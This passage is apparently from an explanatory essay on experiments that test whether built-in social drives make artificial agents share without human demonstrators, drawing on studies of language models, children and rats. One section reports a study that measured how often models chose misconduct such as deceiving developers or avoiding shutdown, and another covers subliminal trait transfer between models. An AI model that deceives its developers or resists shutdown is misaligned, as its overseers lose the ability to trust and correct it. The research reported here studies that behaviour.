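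A language-model agent's instructions can contain a hint to help. For example, the default prompt for Alibaba's Qwen models describes the model as a helpful assistant. An agent that feeds its partner under that prompt may be following instructions, so the test prompt should describe the world and the available actions without mentioning help.

### What a language model has already read

A language model is first pretrained to predict a vast amount of text. This text includes novels and advice columns, which contain many accounts of people helping each other, and question-and-answer forums, where strangers help each other on almost every page. A researcher might hope to create a language-model agent without demonstrators by filtering this material out.

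Filtering can change a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see how text about AI affects how a model acts as an AI assistant. Their filter removed general discussion of AI and unflattering portrayals of intelligent non-humans, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the main training data, which the researchers replaced with more of the remaining text.

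The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and misconduct, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios came from articles and others from textbooks. Two further models received about 1% extra text, in which AI systems faced dilemmas like those in the articles and behaved either well or badly.

| Training text | Misconduct chosen, article scenarios | Misconduct chosen, textbook scenarios |
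|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra text contained nothing based on the textbook scenarios, so the good examples affected behaviour well beyond the situations they described. A small amount of text was enough. After further training for safety and helpfulness, a model trained on the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining chose misconduct 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one trained on them throughout. A few stories about kind agents that slip through a filter could therefore matter, especially if they appear late in pretraining.

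An agent trained with this filter would still have human demonstrators. The filter removed text about AI, but the training data could still include people caring for sick relatives or returning lost wallets. A model that guessed would have chosen misconduct half the time. The filtered model chose it much less often, so something other than text about AI must have guided it. It may have learned about good conduct from stories about people or responded to differences in how the options were worded.

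Filters work better on specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether further training could undo the effect of filtering models' pretraining data in this way. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of text), more than ten times the resistance provided by the best methods applied after pretraining.

Examples of helping are harder to filter out than specialised knowledge because they appear throughout the training data. Removing them all would also remove most of what a model could learn about need, relief and gratitude, which could disable a built-in drive, as with Byrnes's videos.

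A filtered model can also learn the removed material later. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared filtering with a method that suppresses knowledge during pretraining. The method alternately trains a model to predict ordinary text better and medical text worse. At one billion parameters, a suppressed model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one.

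Suppression is a poor way to make a comparison group for a social drive. It pushes the model away from the unwanted text, so a model trained to be bad at predicting kindness might act as if it had learned from unkind demonstrators. The no-demonstrator column needs agents that haven't learned about helping, not agents trained against it. Making a finished model unlearn helping isn't reliable either. Glarou and Jaggi note that further training can rapidly undo the unlearning.

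### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A filter that checks what a text is about can miss a trait that the text passes on. In 2025, researchers reported that one language model could pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing something other than numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

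If a model could pass on kindness through training data unrelated to kindness, a designer could introduce a demonstrator without noticing. Suppose a helpful language model writes thousands of practice problems about finding a route through a maze. A student model trained on them might become slightly more helpful, even though no problem mentions another agent.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a common training method that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small addition:

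W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here B and A are two small tables of numbers, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complicated the change can be. Traits passed best at intermediate ranks that varied by trait. A liking for cats passed best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, while a liking for dolphins didn't pass at all. Training all the weights directly eliminated the effect.

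The prompt also strongly affected how often the trait appeared. Before any training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 13.0% with a blank prompt. A researcher who trains an agent under one prompt and tests it under another could easily miss an inherited trait.

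These experiments concerned favourite animals, trees and bands, so it is unclear how readily a tendency to help would pass in this way. To check, a researcher can instruct one teacher to be kind and another to be selfish, have both write the same practice problems, and filter the two sets identically. The researcher then trains copies of one model on each set and tests them under the prompt they were trained with. If the tendency has not passed through the problems, the copies should share equally often. Generating the problems with an ordinary program is simpler still.

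### When to train from scratch

Researchers can still use a pretrained model to test whether adding a drive makes a difference. They can train copies of the same model with and without Sympathy Reward. Both copies were pretrained on the same stories, so any difference in sharing comes from what happened after pretraining. The comparison also needs a sham drive as a control.

But that result applies only to agents that have already read about helping, so it should be reported in a separate column. Anyone claiming that a drive can produce helping without examples has to start from random weights and control everything the agent sees. So does a designer who plans to use the specification in an agent that learns from experience, as Byrnes imagines, and won't start from human writing.

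Doing this with a language model takes a lot of computing. Each model Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and they could train only one for each set of training text. Agents that start from the same pretrained model also share its quirks, so even a thousand of them can't show whether another model trained on the same text would behave differently. A fair comparison of two sets of training text needs several models for each. Small agents like Yoshida and Man's avoid the problem because they learn from the simulated world rather than from text.

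### Human judgments inside the reward

Even an agent that starts from random weights and trains alone can learn from people through its reward. If the programmer can't read the partner's hunger from the simulator's memory, the agent may need a classifier, a program that estimates hunger or distress from what the agent sees. Designers usually train classifiers on examples that people have labelled, so those people's opinions can end up in the reward.

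If the labels used to train a reward classifier judge conduct, the labellers are clearly hidden demonstrators. Suppose people watch clips of agents and mark each act as kind or unkind, and the classifier then rewards whatever they would have called kind. This reward still counts as an innate drive, but the agent is learning the labellers' idea of good behaviour, much as it would from watching them.

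Labels for feelings can carry opinions too. Suppose labellers rate a partner's hunger at 6 when the partner is alone, but at 8 when a well-fed agent walks past without stopping, because they feel sorry for the partner. With a drive strength of 0.5, the formula for relieving hunger gives the agent a reward of 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1. The partner is no hungrier, but the agent has lost reward because the labellers disapproved of what it did.

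To check whether the labellers' views about sharing have influenced the classifier, the researcher can show it pairs of scenes in which the partner's condition is identical but the learner's behaviour differs. The classifier should give the same estimate for both scenes. If the simulator stores the true hunger level, the researcher can also train a second group of agents on that number and see whether they help as much as the first group. The researcher can also train a new classifier on labels from people with different views about sharing. If agents using the two classifiers behave differently, the labels are affecting them. Yoshida and Man's self-decoder avoids the problem altogether.

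Labels that people continue to supply during the agent's life are a bigger problem, because the labellers can react to the agent and correct it as a teacher would. The classifier should stay frozen, and its weights should be part of the written specification. Otherwise, a team that copies the specification but hires new labellers will give its agents a different drive.

### An audit before the first run

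Knockouts can give early warning of a hidden demonstrator. If agents with no social drives often feed hungry partners in the no-demonstrator column, either they are learning to help from something the researcher hasn't removed or the task itself rewards helping. Knockouts won't reveal every source, though, because some affect only agents with a drive. For example, praise for kindness has no effect on an agent without Approval Reward. Researchers therefore need to check each possible source separately.

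| Possible source | Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Peers | Raise some agents as the only learner in their world | They share less than agents raised in cohorts |
| Shared learning | Give every agent its own network and store of experience | Sharing falls when the agents are separate |
| Warm-up bots | Replace passing games with side-by-side tasks | Agents share less after the side-by-side tasks |
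| Instructions | Remove any mention of help from the prompt | Sharing falls under the new prompt |
| Pretraining | Repeat the experiment from random weights, in a world without text | The drive no longer produces sharing, even though the agents can recognise hunger and deliver food |
| Data written by another model | Compare data from kind and selfish teachers, under the training prompt | The two groups of students share at different rates |
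| Reward labels | Show the classifier scenes that differ only in the learner's conduct | Its estimate of the partner's hunger changes |

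## Exposing agents to selfish or norm-breaking demonstrators

An agent that learned to help without any demonstrators to copy may still stop helping once it lives among selfish agents. A team that plans to reuse a specification of drives in a society it doesn't control needs to know how much selfish or norm-breaking behaviour an agent can see before it stops helping.

Selfish demonstrators help separate a drive to help from copying because the two push the agent in opposite directions. When an agent with such a drive grows up among sharers, both push it towards sharing, so either could explain why it shares. If it grows up among hoarders and keeps sharing, its drive has outweighed their example. If it hoards, it may still have the drive, but the example may have outweighed it. For instance, if giving a gift loses the agent 2 units of reward and the drive adds 3, the agent gains only 1 unit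 by giving, and a strong tendency to copy could outweigh that.

### Four kinds of bad example

| Demonstrator | What it does when a partner is hungry | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Carries its spare food to its own store | Whether the drive outweighs an example that would save the learner food |
| Harmful | Knocks food out of the partner's reach and gains nothing | Whether the drive stops the learner from copying an act that hurts |
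| Incompetent | Carries food towards the partner but drops it two squares short | Whether the learner copies movements or pursues a result |
| Norm-bound | Feeds partners on white squares and ignores those on black ones | Whether the learner keeps an arbitrary rule that leaves a partner hungry |

Selfish demonstrators reveal little about copying in agents without social drives, which have a reason to hoard anyway because giving food away reduces their reward. Harmful demonstrators are more informative here. A knockout gains nothing by knocking food away from a partner, so if it does this more often than knockouts that never saw it done, it is probably copying. An agent with Sympathy Reward loses reward for the same act. If the drive has a weight of 0.6 and the partner's condition worsens by 5 units, the agent loses 3 units of reward each time.

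If incompetent demonstrators drop the food two squares short of the partner, an agent that copies their movements will drop it there too, much as DeepMind's agent kept repeating its bot's wrong route. An agent with Sympathy Reward gets no reward until the partner eats, so it has a reason to carry the food the rest of the way. But an agent that has inferred what the demonstrators were trying to do might also deliver the food. The test can therefore show whether an agent is copying movements or pursuing a goal, but not whether that goal was innate.

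Children readily pick up arbitrary rules. *Give as I give* (Blake, Corbit and colleagues, 2016) reports that preschoolers who watch an adult open a puzzle box tend to copy every step, even those that obviously do nothing. They copy more closely when the adult says that everyone does it this way than when the adult talks about the object being made. In the food-sharing world, an agent with a strong enough Sympathy Reward should feed a hungry partner on a black square, despite the rule against it. An agent that only copies should leave the partner hungry, and so should an approval-driven agent if the onlookers care about the rule.

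The onlookers also determine whether a selfish demonstrator is breaking a norm. A hoarder breaks a norm if the agents around it despise hoarding, but conforms if they admire it. An agent that copies what it sees has no reason to treat the two cases differently, but an agent with Approval Reward does.

### Matching the demonstrators and varying the dose

Hoarders and sharers should be equally good at finding food and look equally well fed. Hoarders keep more food, so a learner that prefers to copy healthy-looking agents would copy them for that reason. The researcher can prevent this by scripting the demonstrators' visible energy so that it doesn't depend on what they do with their food. Hoarding should also be as noticeable as sharing. A demonstrator that stands still while its partner starves gives the learner very little to copy, so the hoarder should carry its food to a store as far away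 as the partner.

The demonstrators should be present from the start of training. Otherwise the learner may already have a habit of sharing, and the experiment will measure how well that habit lasts. The researcher should also confirm that the learner copies these demonstrators, using a neutral behaviour such as the route around the five posts.

A dose-response design, which drug researchers use to compare different amounts of a medicine, can show how much selfishness it takes to change the agent. With four demonstrators, the researcher can make none, one, two, three or all of them selfish. A simple model shows what this adds. Let p be the probability that the agent shares and s the fraction of demonstrators that are selfish:

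log[p/(1 − p)] = b + g + c × (1 − 2s)

The left side, called the log-odds, is zero when the agent shares half the time. On the right, b is the effect of the task's own payoffs, g is the effect of the drives, and c is the strength of copying. If b = −1, c = 2, and the drives contribute g = 2, the agents share at these rates:

| Selfish demonstrators | Full specification | No social drives | Difference |
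|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 25% | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| 50% | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 75% | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| 100% | 27% | 5% | 22 points |

The drives look more than twice as effective in a mixed society as in a uniform one, though g is the same in both. Even the knockouts share most of the time when they live among sharers, and agents with drives usually don't share when everyone around them hoards. A researcher who tested only uniform societies could easily underestimate the drives.

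The switching point, the fraction of selfish demonstrators at which the agent shares half the time, is useful to report. In this model it is ½ + (b + g)/(2c), or 75% with the drives and 25% without them. It depends on copying as well as on the drives. If c were 4 instead of 2, the switching points would be 62.5% and 37.5%, and the drives would seem weaker. Switching points are therefore comparable across specifications only if the agents copy neutral habits equally strongly.

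The shape of the curve is another clue. If an agent imitates one demonstrator at random, its sharing will fall linearly as hoarders replace sharers. An agent that follows the majority will switch abruptly at 50%. Approval Reward can also produce an abrupt switch, but at any point. Take the earlier agent with an approval weight of 0.5, a partner whose gratitude is worth 2, and onlookers whose admiration or contempt is worth 3. If the onlookers' reactions are averaged, the agent gains by giving as long as 0.5 × [2 + 3 × (1 − 2s)] is more than the 2 units it gives up, so s, the fraction of demonstrators who hoard, must be below one-sixth. A single hoarder among four demonstrators would stop this agent from sharing.

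To make a quarter of the examples selfish, the researcher can have one of the four demonstrators always hoard, or have all four hoard a quarter of the time. Only the first method lets the learner choose whom to follow, so the researcher should decide in advance which kind of society the experiment represents. Running the three intermediate doses for all five specifications would increase the grid from 15 arms to 30. Running them only for the full specification and the agents without social drives would add only six arms.

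### A selfish partner in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested how people respond to a helpful or selfish partner. They recruited 300 American adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen. Each soup takes three onions and earns its chef 10 points. The left-hand chef has onions close to the stove, while the right-hand chef has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this takes time they could spend making soup.

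Each participant played three 60-second rounds. In rounds 1 and 3 they had the easy side, and the chef on the hard side called for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed. This chef was a bot, though the participants didn't know that. In round 2 they had the hard side, and the researchers randomly paired half of them with a bot that put onions on the bridge and the other half with a bot that never shared.

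Participants who had received help shared roughly twice as many onions per soup in round 3 as in round 1. Those who had met the selfish bot showed no significant change. Both groups had spent a round on the hard side, so needing help themselves was not enough to make people more generous.

These results don't show that people resist selfish examples. In the first round, participants gave the other chef 476 of the 2,958 onion deliveries that the researchers extracted, or 16%, so a selfish example had little room to reduce sharing. Oliveira and colleagues also tested the two groups separately. A direct test of whether one group changed more than the other would be better evidence, although with results this far apart it would probably support the same conclusion.

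The helpful bot gave the participants onions as well as setting an example, so they may have shared later to return the favour, or because they had discovered how useful the bridge was. A cleaner version would have participants watch one bot help or ignore another, without receiving anything themselves. The stakes were also low, since the researchers paid people for taking part, whatever their score, and giving away an onion lost them only points in a game.

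### What demonstrations can produce without a drive

Oliveira and colleagues then trained artificial agents on what people had done in round 1, before anyone had met the helpful or selfish bot in round 2. The agents had no built-in social drive and learned through inverse reinforcement learning. The program starts with an estimate of the reward function behind the players' choices and trains a policy to maximise it. It then compares how often the policy and the humans reach each situation in the game. If, for example, the humans end up with an onion on the bridge more often than the policy does, the program raises the reward for that situation, trains a new policy, and repeats the comparison.

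The researchers trained one agent on Latino participants, one on White participants, one only on deliveries to the bridge (sharing), and one only on deliveries to the player's own pot (selfish). They compared how much reward each agent's learned reward function gave for sharing an onion and for cooking with it. The agent trained only on sharing valued sharing most, followed by the agents trained on Latino participants, on White participants, and on selfish deliveries alone. In six new kitchen layouts, without further training, the agent trained on Latino participants still valued sharing more than the one trained on White participants.

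Sharing varied much more among individuals than between the two human groups. An earlier version of the study, Oliveira, Li and colleagues' *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), reports that race, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and gender also affected sharing, so the two agents may have learned a gender difference as well as a cultural one. This problem doesn't affect the agents trained only on sharing or only on selfish deliveries.

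All four agents then faced a different problem, in which they could keep their money or donate it one unit at a time to a poorer agent. Both had expenses averaging 1.2 units per step. The learner's income averaged about 1.25 units per step and the poorer agent's about 0.25, so the poorer agent would soon run out without help, and the learner had almost nothing to spare. The researchers carried over two values from the cooking game by treating onions as an example of a resource:

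| Training data | Value of having the resource | Value of the other agent having it |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish deliveries only | 1 | 0 |
| White participants | 1 | 0.08 |
| Latino participants | 1 | 0.27 |
| Shared onions only | 1 | 1 |

The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often than the one trained on White participants. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out, although nobody had shown them anything about money.

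These values resemble the social drive that Yoshida and Man built into their agents, which counted a partner's need half as much as the agent's own. Someone who saw only the final reward functions could mistake a learned value of 0.27 for a built-in one.

The designers chose what the reward function could refer to, including whether the other agent had an onion. They also linked onions to money by hand. Without these choices, the agents might have learned to put onions on a bridge and nothing more general.

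### Children with stingy parents

Children have had years of upbringing before they reach a laboratory, so experiments on them can't isolate an inborn drive. But these experiments can show how people respond when a demonstrator's example conflicts with what they are already inclined to do.

Blake and colleagues tested 163 children in Boston and 154 in villages in Andhra Pradesh, India, all aged three to eight. Children watched a parent divide ten sweets with someone else. The researchers had privately asked some parents to give away nine and others to give away one. In a control group, the parent chose behind a screen instead. The child then divided ten sweets behind the screen, where nobody could see.

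| Result | Boston | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| Gave exactly one sweet after a stingy parent | 25% | 43% |
| Gave exactly one sweet in the control group | 2% | 0% |
| Gave more than five after a generous parent | 7% | 43% |
| Gave more than five in the control group | 8% | 7% |

Stingy parents reduced giving in both places, but generous parents increased it only in India. The Indian children weren't more generous to begin with, since the control groups in the two places gave similar amounts. Neither kind of parent affected the three- and four-year-olds in India.

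Many children seem to have copied the amount, giving away exactly one sweet as the parent did. A child who took the parent's stinginess as permission to be selfish could have kept all ten.

If the researchers had tested only generous parents, they might have concluded that the Boston children ignored their parents' example. In this experiment, the inclination already present was self-interest, and stingy parents pushed in the same direction. Generous parents pushed against it, and in Boston they failed. The reason may not be self-interest alone. Blake and colleagues point out that American children as young as three regard an equal split as the rule, which may put a ceiling on what they give. (83% of the American parents who answered a questionnaire said children learn to share from their parents, compared with 73% of the Indian parents.)

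Statements about what is right can also change children's choices, even when the speaker doesn't demonstrate the behaviour. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) studied 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies, from hunter-gatherers to city dwellers. Participants chose between keeping two rewards and keeping one while giving the other to an anonymous peer. Before choosing, they watched a video of a local adult thinking aloud about the options. In six societies, some children heard that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, others heard the reverse, and a third group heard that either choice was OK.

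The generous message raised the log-odds of sharing by 1.47, and the selfish message lowered them by 1.00. A child who would otherwise have had a 30% chance of sharing would have about a 65% chance after the generous message and a 14% chance after the selfish one. The generous message had a reliable effect from about age six or seven overall, and by age four in Berlin and Phoenix. The selfish message had a less consistent effect, perhaps because children in some societies seldom shared anyway.

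A generous message worked in Phoenix but generous parents had no effect in Boston, possibly because the parents only acted and didn't say what was right, as the message did. Blake and colleagues mention an earlier American experiment in which children gave away more than half after a generous adult repeatedly told them they should. The tasks also differed in that following the message meant sharing equally, whereas copying the generous parent meant giving away nine sweets out of ten.

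House and colleagues also found something like a natural dose-response curve across societies. About 20% of Shuar and Hadza adults shared, compared with 54% of adults in the American sample. From about age eight, children's choices increasingly resembled those of the adults around them. This pattern can't show what caused the resemblance, because children have much in common with those adults besides exposure to their example.

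### Demonstrators who praise one thing and do another

A child who is stingy like a parent may be imitating the parent or may assume that the parent would approve. The same ambiguity arises when an agent hoards among demonstrators who both hoard and praise hoarding. To separate the two explanations, the researcher can vary the demonstrators' behaviour independently of what they praise.

| Demonstrators | Copying | Approval Reward | Strong Sympathy Reward |
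|---|---|---|---|
| Share and praise sharing | Shares | Shares | Shares |
| Hoard but praise sharing | Hoards | Shares | Shares |
| Share but praise hoarding | Shares | Hoards | Shares |
| Hoard and praise hoarding | Hoards | Hoards | Shares |

*Teaching Children Do As I Do* (1982), a second-hand account in a magazine of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, describes an experiment of this design that the psychologist James Bryan published in 1968. Adults acted charitably or greedily in front of children while preaching either charity or greed. The children did what the adults did, whatever the adults had preached. Rowcliffe's *115 Children & Generosity* summarises a similar result from the psychologist J. Rushton, who studied 140 children aged 7 to 11. Seeing someone donate to charity increased the children's donations more than being told that donating was important.

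Bryan and his colleague Walbek published further experiments on words and deeds in 1970, in which an adult's example also had a limited effect on children. Blake and colleagues list this work among several studies in which children who saw an adult give away more than half still gave less than half, on average.

What an adult says can still add to the effect of the adult's example. Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967), in *Preaching and Practicing*, varied whether an adult taught a strict or lenient standard for rewarding oneself, and which standard the adult followed. Children kept most closely to the strict standard when the adult both taught and followed it. How much words influence a child may depend on whether they sound like a rule to follow or a general opinion about charity.

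Preaching is also a poor substitute for approval, because someone who says that charity is good tells a child what might win approval but shows no feeling about the child. *Training Charity in Children* (Bryan and Midlarsky, 1967) came closer to testing approval itself. It gave 160 girls in the first four school grades one of ten kinds of training. The girls gave up sweets when they had a warm relationship with the experimenter and she also showed that the sacrifice pleased her. Warmth alone worked no better than no training, and neither did expressions of pleasure alone.

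Approval Reward predicts this, because it requires both a liked person and that person's good opinion. Sympathy Reward would predict it too, since a girl might give up her sweets to make someone she liked happy. A follow-up could have the experimenter show the same pleasure when a machine takes the sweets away. Sympathy would still give the girl a reason to let the machine have them, but approval would not.

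Approval may matter little for some kinds of help. In *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children*, Warneken and Tomasello (2013) gave two-year-olds a chance to help an unfamiliar adult get an out-of-reach object. Whether a parent was present or encouraged them made no difference. But handing someone an object is a much smaller sacrifice for a toddler than giving up sweets, so children may need less encouragement to do it.

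In a simulation, a script can control the demonstrators' reactions separately from their behaviour. Approval Reward responds only if the reactions concern what the learner itself does and the learner likes the demonstrators. The five posts can be used to check both conditions. The demonstrators go round the posts clockwise but show approval of agents that go anticlockwise, and both routes open the box. A learner that goes clockwise is mainly copying, while one that goes anticlockwise is mainly seeking approval. Neither route helps or harms anyone, so Sympathy Reward for a partner's hunger can't affect the choice. If approval doesn't influence the learner's route, its failure to respond to praise for sharing isn't evidence about sharing in particular.

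### Two routes to valuing generosity

An agent with drives for both approval and sympathy may combine them, though the praise-and-practice table treats them as rivals. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways someone called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the person-first route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs, so he becomes one to win their approval and eventually feels proud of it even when they aren't around.

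On the desire-first route, Bob already loves wine. When he meets someone who talks enthusiastically about it, he comes to admire that person because he enjoys the subject. He then wants that person's approval, and being a connoisseur is a good way to get it. His own tastes therefore partly determine whose opinions shape him. Byrnes also suspects that thoughts about one's own enjoyment and other people's get mixed up in a way that makes sharing an interest rewarding, but he is still unsure how this would work. He regards the two routes as ends of a spectrum.

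He thinks the desire-first route is more promising for AI. With the person-first route, programmers could choose whose approval the AI wants, but they would have little control over which of that person's preferences it learned to satisfy.

In a society of hoarders, a person-first agent should stop sharing if the agents it admires value hoarding, because it values sharing only if they do. An agent that already enjoys its partner's relief, because of Sympathy Reward, may come to admire the few sharers it meets and care more about their approval than about the majority's contempt. Its sympathy and its desire for approval would then support each other.

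A mixed society can test this. Suppose three of the four demonstrators are hoarders who despise givers, while the fourth is a sharer who admires them. A desire-first agent should spend more time near the sharer and react more strongly to its approval. Replacing the sharer with a fourth hoarder should reduce the agent's giving by much more than one extra bad example normally would. Removing either drive should weaken this effect, because Sympathy Reward gives the agent its own reason to prefer the sharer, and Approval Reward makes the sharer's good opinion rewarding.

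If the agent still shares among four hoarders, that doesn't rule out the desire-first route, because it might still be imagining the approval of a sharer it once knew. Byrnes notes that people can be motivated by how they would look to a cartoon character or to Jesus. Agents in the all-hoarder arm should therefore never have met a sharer.

### Does resistance prove that there is a drive?

An agent may keep sharing among hoarders because it learns poorly, or because the task rewards sharing enough that the agent needs no built-in drive to do it. The knockouts and the neutral habit help distinguish these explanations.

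| Full specification, among hoarders | No social drives, among hoarders | Neutral habit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps sharing | Hoards | Both copy it | The drives outweighed the example |
| Keeps sharing | Keeps sharing | Both copy it | The task rewards sharing, or both learned it from another source |
| Keeps sharing | Hoards | Neither copies it | The drives produce sharing, but their resistance to example is untested |
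| Hoards | Hoards | Both copy it | The example outweighed the drives, or they were too weak to produce sharing at all |
| Hoards | Keeps sharing | Both copy it | The drives made the agent adopt the hoarders' values, as Approval Reward can |

When both groups hoard, the no-demonstrator results show why. If agents with the full specification shared without a demonstrator, the hoarding demonstrators probably changed their behaviour.

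An agent that copies a harmless habit might still not copy behaviour that reduces its reward. *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children* (White, 1967) gives some support to this objection. It compared children who only watched a charitable adult with children who also practised giving. When the stakes were reasonably high, watching alone was not enough to make them give.

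The researcher can answer the objection by measuring how much reward an agent will give up to copy others. The demonstrators take a long way round the five posts, and the researcher gradually increases the food the learner loses by taking the detour, until it follows them only half the time. Suppose this happens at a loss of 0.6 units. If the agent's drive makes giving worth 1 unit more than keeping, it should go on sharing among hoarders, because copying them would mean giving up more than 0.6 units. If the agent would accept a loss of 1.5 units, it should hoard. If it keeps sharing anyway, the drive's known strength can't explain the result, and the researcher should check whether the agent ever saw the hoarders store their food. The prediction is only rough, because it assumes that agents copy a route as readily as they copy a choice about food.

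A drive is itself a kind of payoff, so the complaint about payoffs must distinguish rewards built into the agent's specification from rewards that come from the task, such as favours returned by partners it has fed. If the task rewarded sharing, agents with the drive knocked out would receive that reward too and keep sharing.

Even if the drives explain why agents keep helping among selfish demonstrators, the reason may be the size of the reward rather than its social purpose. To test this, the researcher can take the agents that earn reward for refilling a storage tank and raise them among demonstrators that walk past empty tanks. If these agents keep refilling tanks as persistently as the other agents keep feeding partners, any reward of that size would have sustained the behaviour despite the demonstrators. A designer could still use that result, because the specification sets the size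 of the reward.

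## Swapping agents between demonstrator populations

Scripted demonstrators do exactly what the researcher wants, which makes their influence easy to measure. But in a society that a designer might build, the older agents would have drives too. A newcomer would share their specification and grow up watching the behaviour it had produced. The specification could therefore affect the newcomer both directly, through its own reward, and indirectly, through the older agents' example.

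Cross-fostering distinguishes a built-in drive from copying by swapping learners between two types of demonstrator. For artificial agents, one type developed under specification A and the other under specification B.

### Reading the four cells

Suppose A-type agents share food at 80% of opportunities when they live with their own type, and B-type agents at 10%. The researcher raises some new learners of each type among A-type demonstrators and others among B-type demonstrators. Each of the last three columns shows how often the learners would share if a different explanation accounted for the whole of the original gap.

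| Learner | Demonstrators | Only the specification matters | Only upbringing matters | Sharing requires both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A | B | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | A | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| B | B | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The top and bottom rows are the same under every explanation, so comparing two intact societies can't show why they differ. The explanations differ only in the two middle rows, where the agents have been swapped.

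If Y(A, B) is the sharing rate of A-type learners that grew up among B-type demonstrators, the four rates give three measures:

Specification effect = ½ × [Y(A, A) − Y(B, A)] + ½ × [Y(A, B) − Y(B, B)]

Upbringing effect = ½ × [Y(A, A) − Y(A, B)] + ½ × [Y(B, A) − Y(B, B)]

Interaction = [Y(A, A) − Y(B, A)] − [Y(A, B) − Y(B, B)]

The specification and upbringing effects always sum to Y(A, A) − Y(B, B), the gap between the original societies. Suppose A-type learners share 80% of the time among A-type demonstrators and 60% among B-type demonstrators, while B-type learners share 40% of the time among A-type demonstrators and 10% among B-type demonstrators. The specification then accounts for 45 points of the 70-point gap and upbringing for 25, with an interaction of −10.

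As in the factorial grid, averages are misleading when the interaction is large. If agents share only when they have both the A-type specification and an A-type upbringing, the interaction is 70 points and the formulas attribute 35 points each to specification and upbringing. Yet A-type agents in a B-type society would share no more than the locals.

B can be a knockout with no social drives, and then the swap repeats part of the factorial grid with live demonstrators. B can also be a rival specification, such as one with more Approval Reward and less Sympathy Reward, and then the swap shows how each agent fares in a society shaped by the other.

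### Transfer within the same type

Moving a learner to a new family can change the learner, whichever family it joins. Cox, So and Rissman (2013), in *Foster Dams Rear Fighters*, studied two strains of mice, DBA and B6. DBA males attack intruders sooner than B6 males, and the researchers tested whether mothers contribute to this difference. On the day of birth, they left some pups with their own mothers, gave others to a foster mother of the same strain, and gave the rest to a foster mother of the other strain.

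B6 males raised by DBA mothers attacked sooner than B6 males raised by their own mothers, as the researchers had predicted. But B6 males raised by B6 foster mothers also attacked sooner. Without that group, the results would have suggested that DBA mothers made the pups aggressive. The care that foster mothers gave is a likelier cause. Cox and colleagues found that B6 mothers with foster pups licked them less and spent more time off the nest than B6 mothers with their own pups.

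Fostering had no effect on DBA males, so each type of learner needs its own control group.

A simpler control is to handle the young and return them to their own parents. *Cross Fostering Experiments Suggest That Mice Songs Are Innate* used this control, handling these pups in the same way as the fostered ones. This controls for any effect of handling, but it would have missed what happened to the B6 males, because returned pups still get their own mother's care.

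For simulated agents, the equivalent of same-strain fostering is to raise an A-type learner among A-type demonstrators from a different cohort. This learner joins strangers, just as an A-type learner placed in a B-type population does. Comparing it with A-type learners raised in their original cohort shows how much the transfer itself matters.

### Rats that grew up with another strain

Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, used fostering to study helping. They put a male rat in an arena with another male shut in a clear plastic tube, with a door designed to open only from the outside. If the free rat hadn't opened the door after 40 minutes, an experimenter opened it halfway, and both rats stayed in the arena until the end of the hour-long session. They ran one session a day for 12 days. A rat counted as an "opener"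 if it opened the door on two days in a row and at least three times in all.

All the free rats were Sprague-Dawleys, a white strain. The researchers fostered some of them by moving them as newborns into litters of Long-Evans rats, which have black markings on the head. After about six days, each litter had just one Sprague-Dawley pup. He grew up with a Long-Evans mother and littermates, then lived with one of the Long-Evans males until testing began at two months.

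| Free Sprague-Dawley rats | Became openers for Sprague-Dawley strangers | Became openers for Long-Evans strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Not fostered | 10 of 12 (83%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Fostered with Long-Evans rats | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |

Normally reared rats mostly freed strangers of their own strain and left those of the other strain in the tube. Fostered rats mostly freed strangers of the other strain and left their own. The one fostered rat that regularly freed Sprague-Dawleys had spent 11 days with other Sprague-Dawley pups, longer than any other fostered rat, and was the only one to have been with them while his eyes were open.

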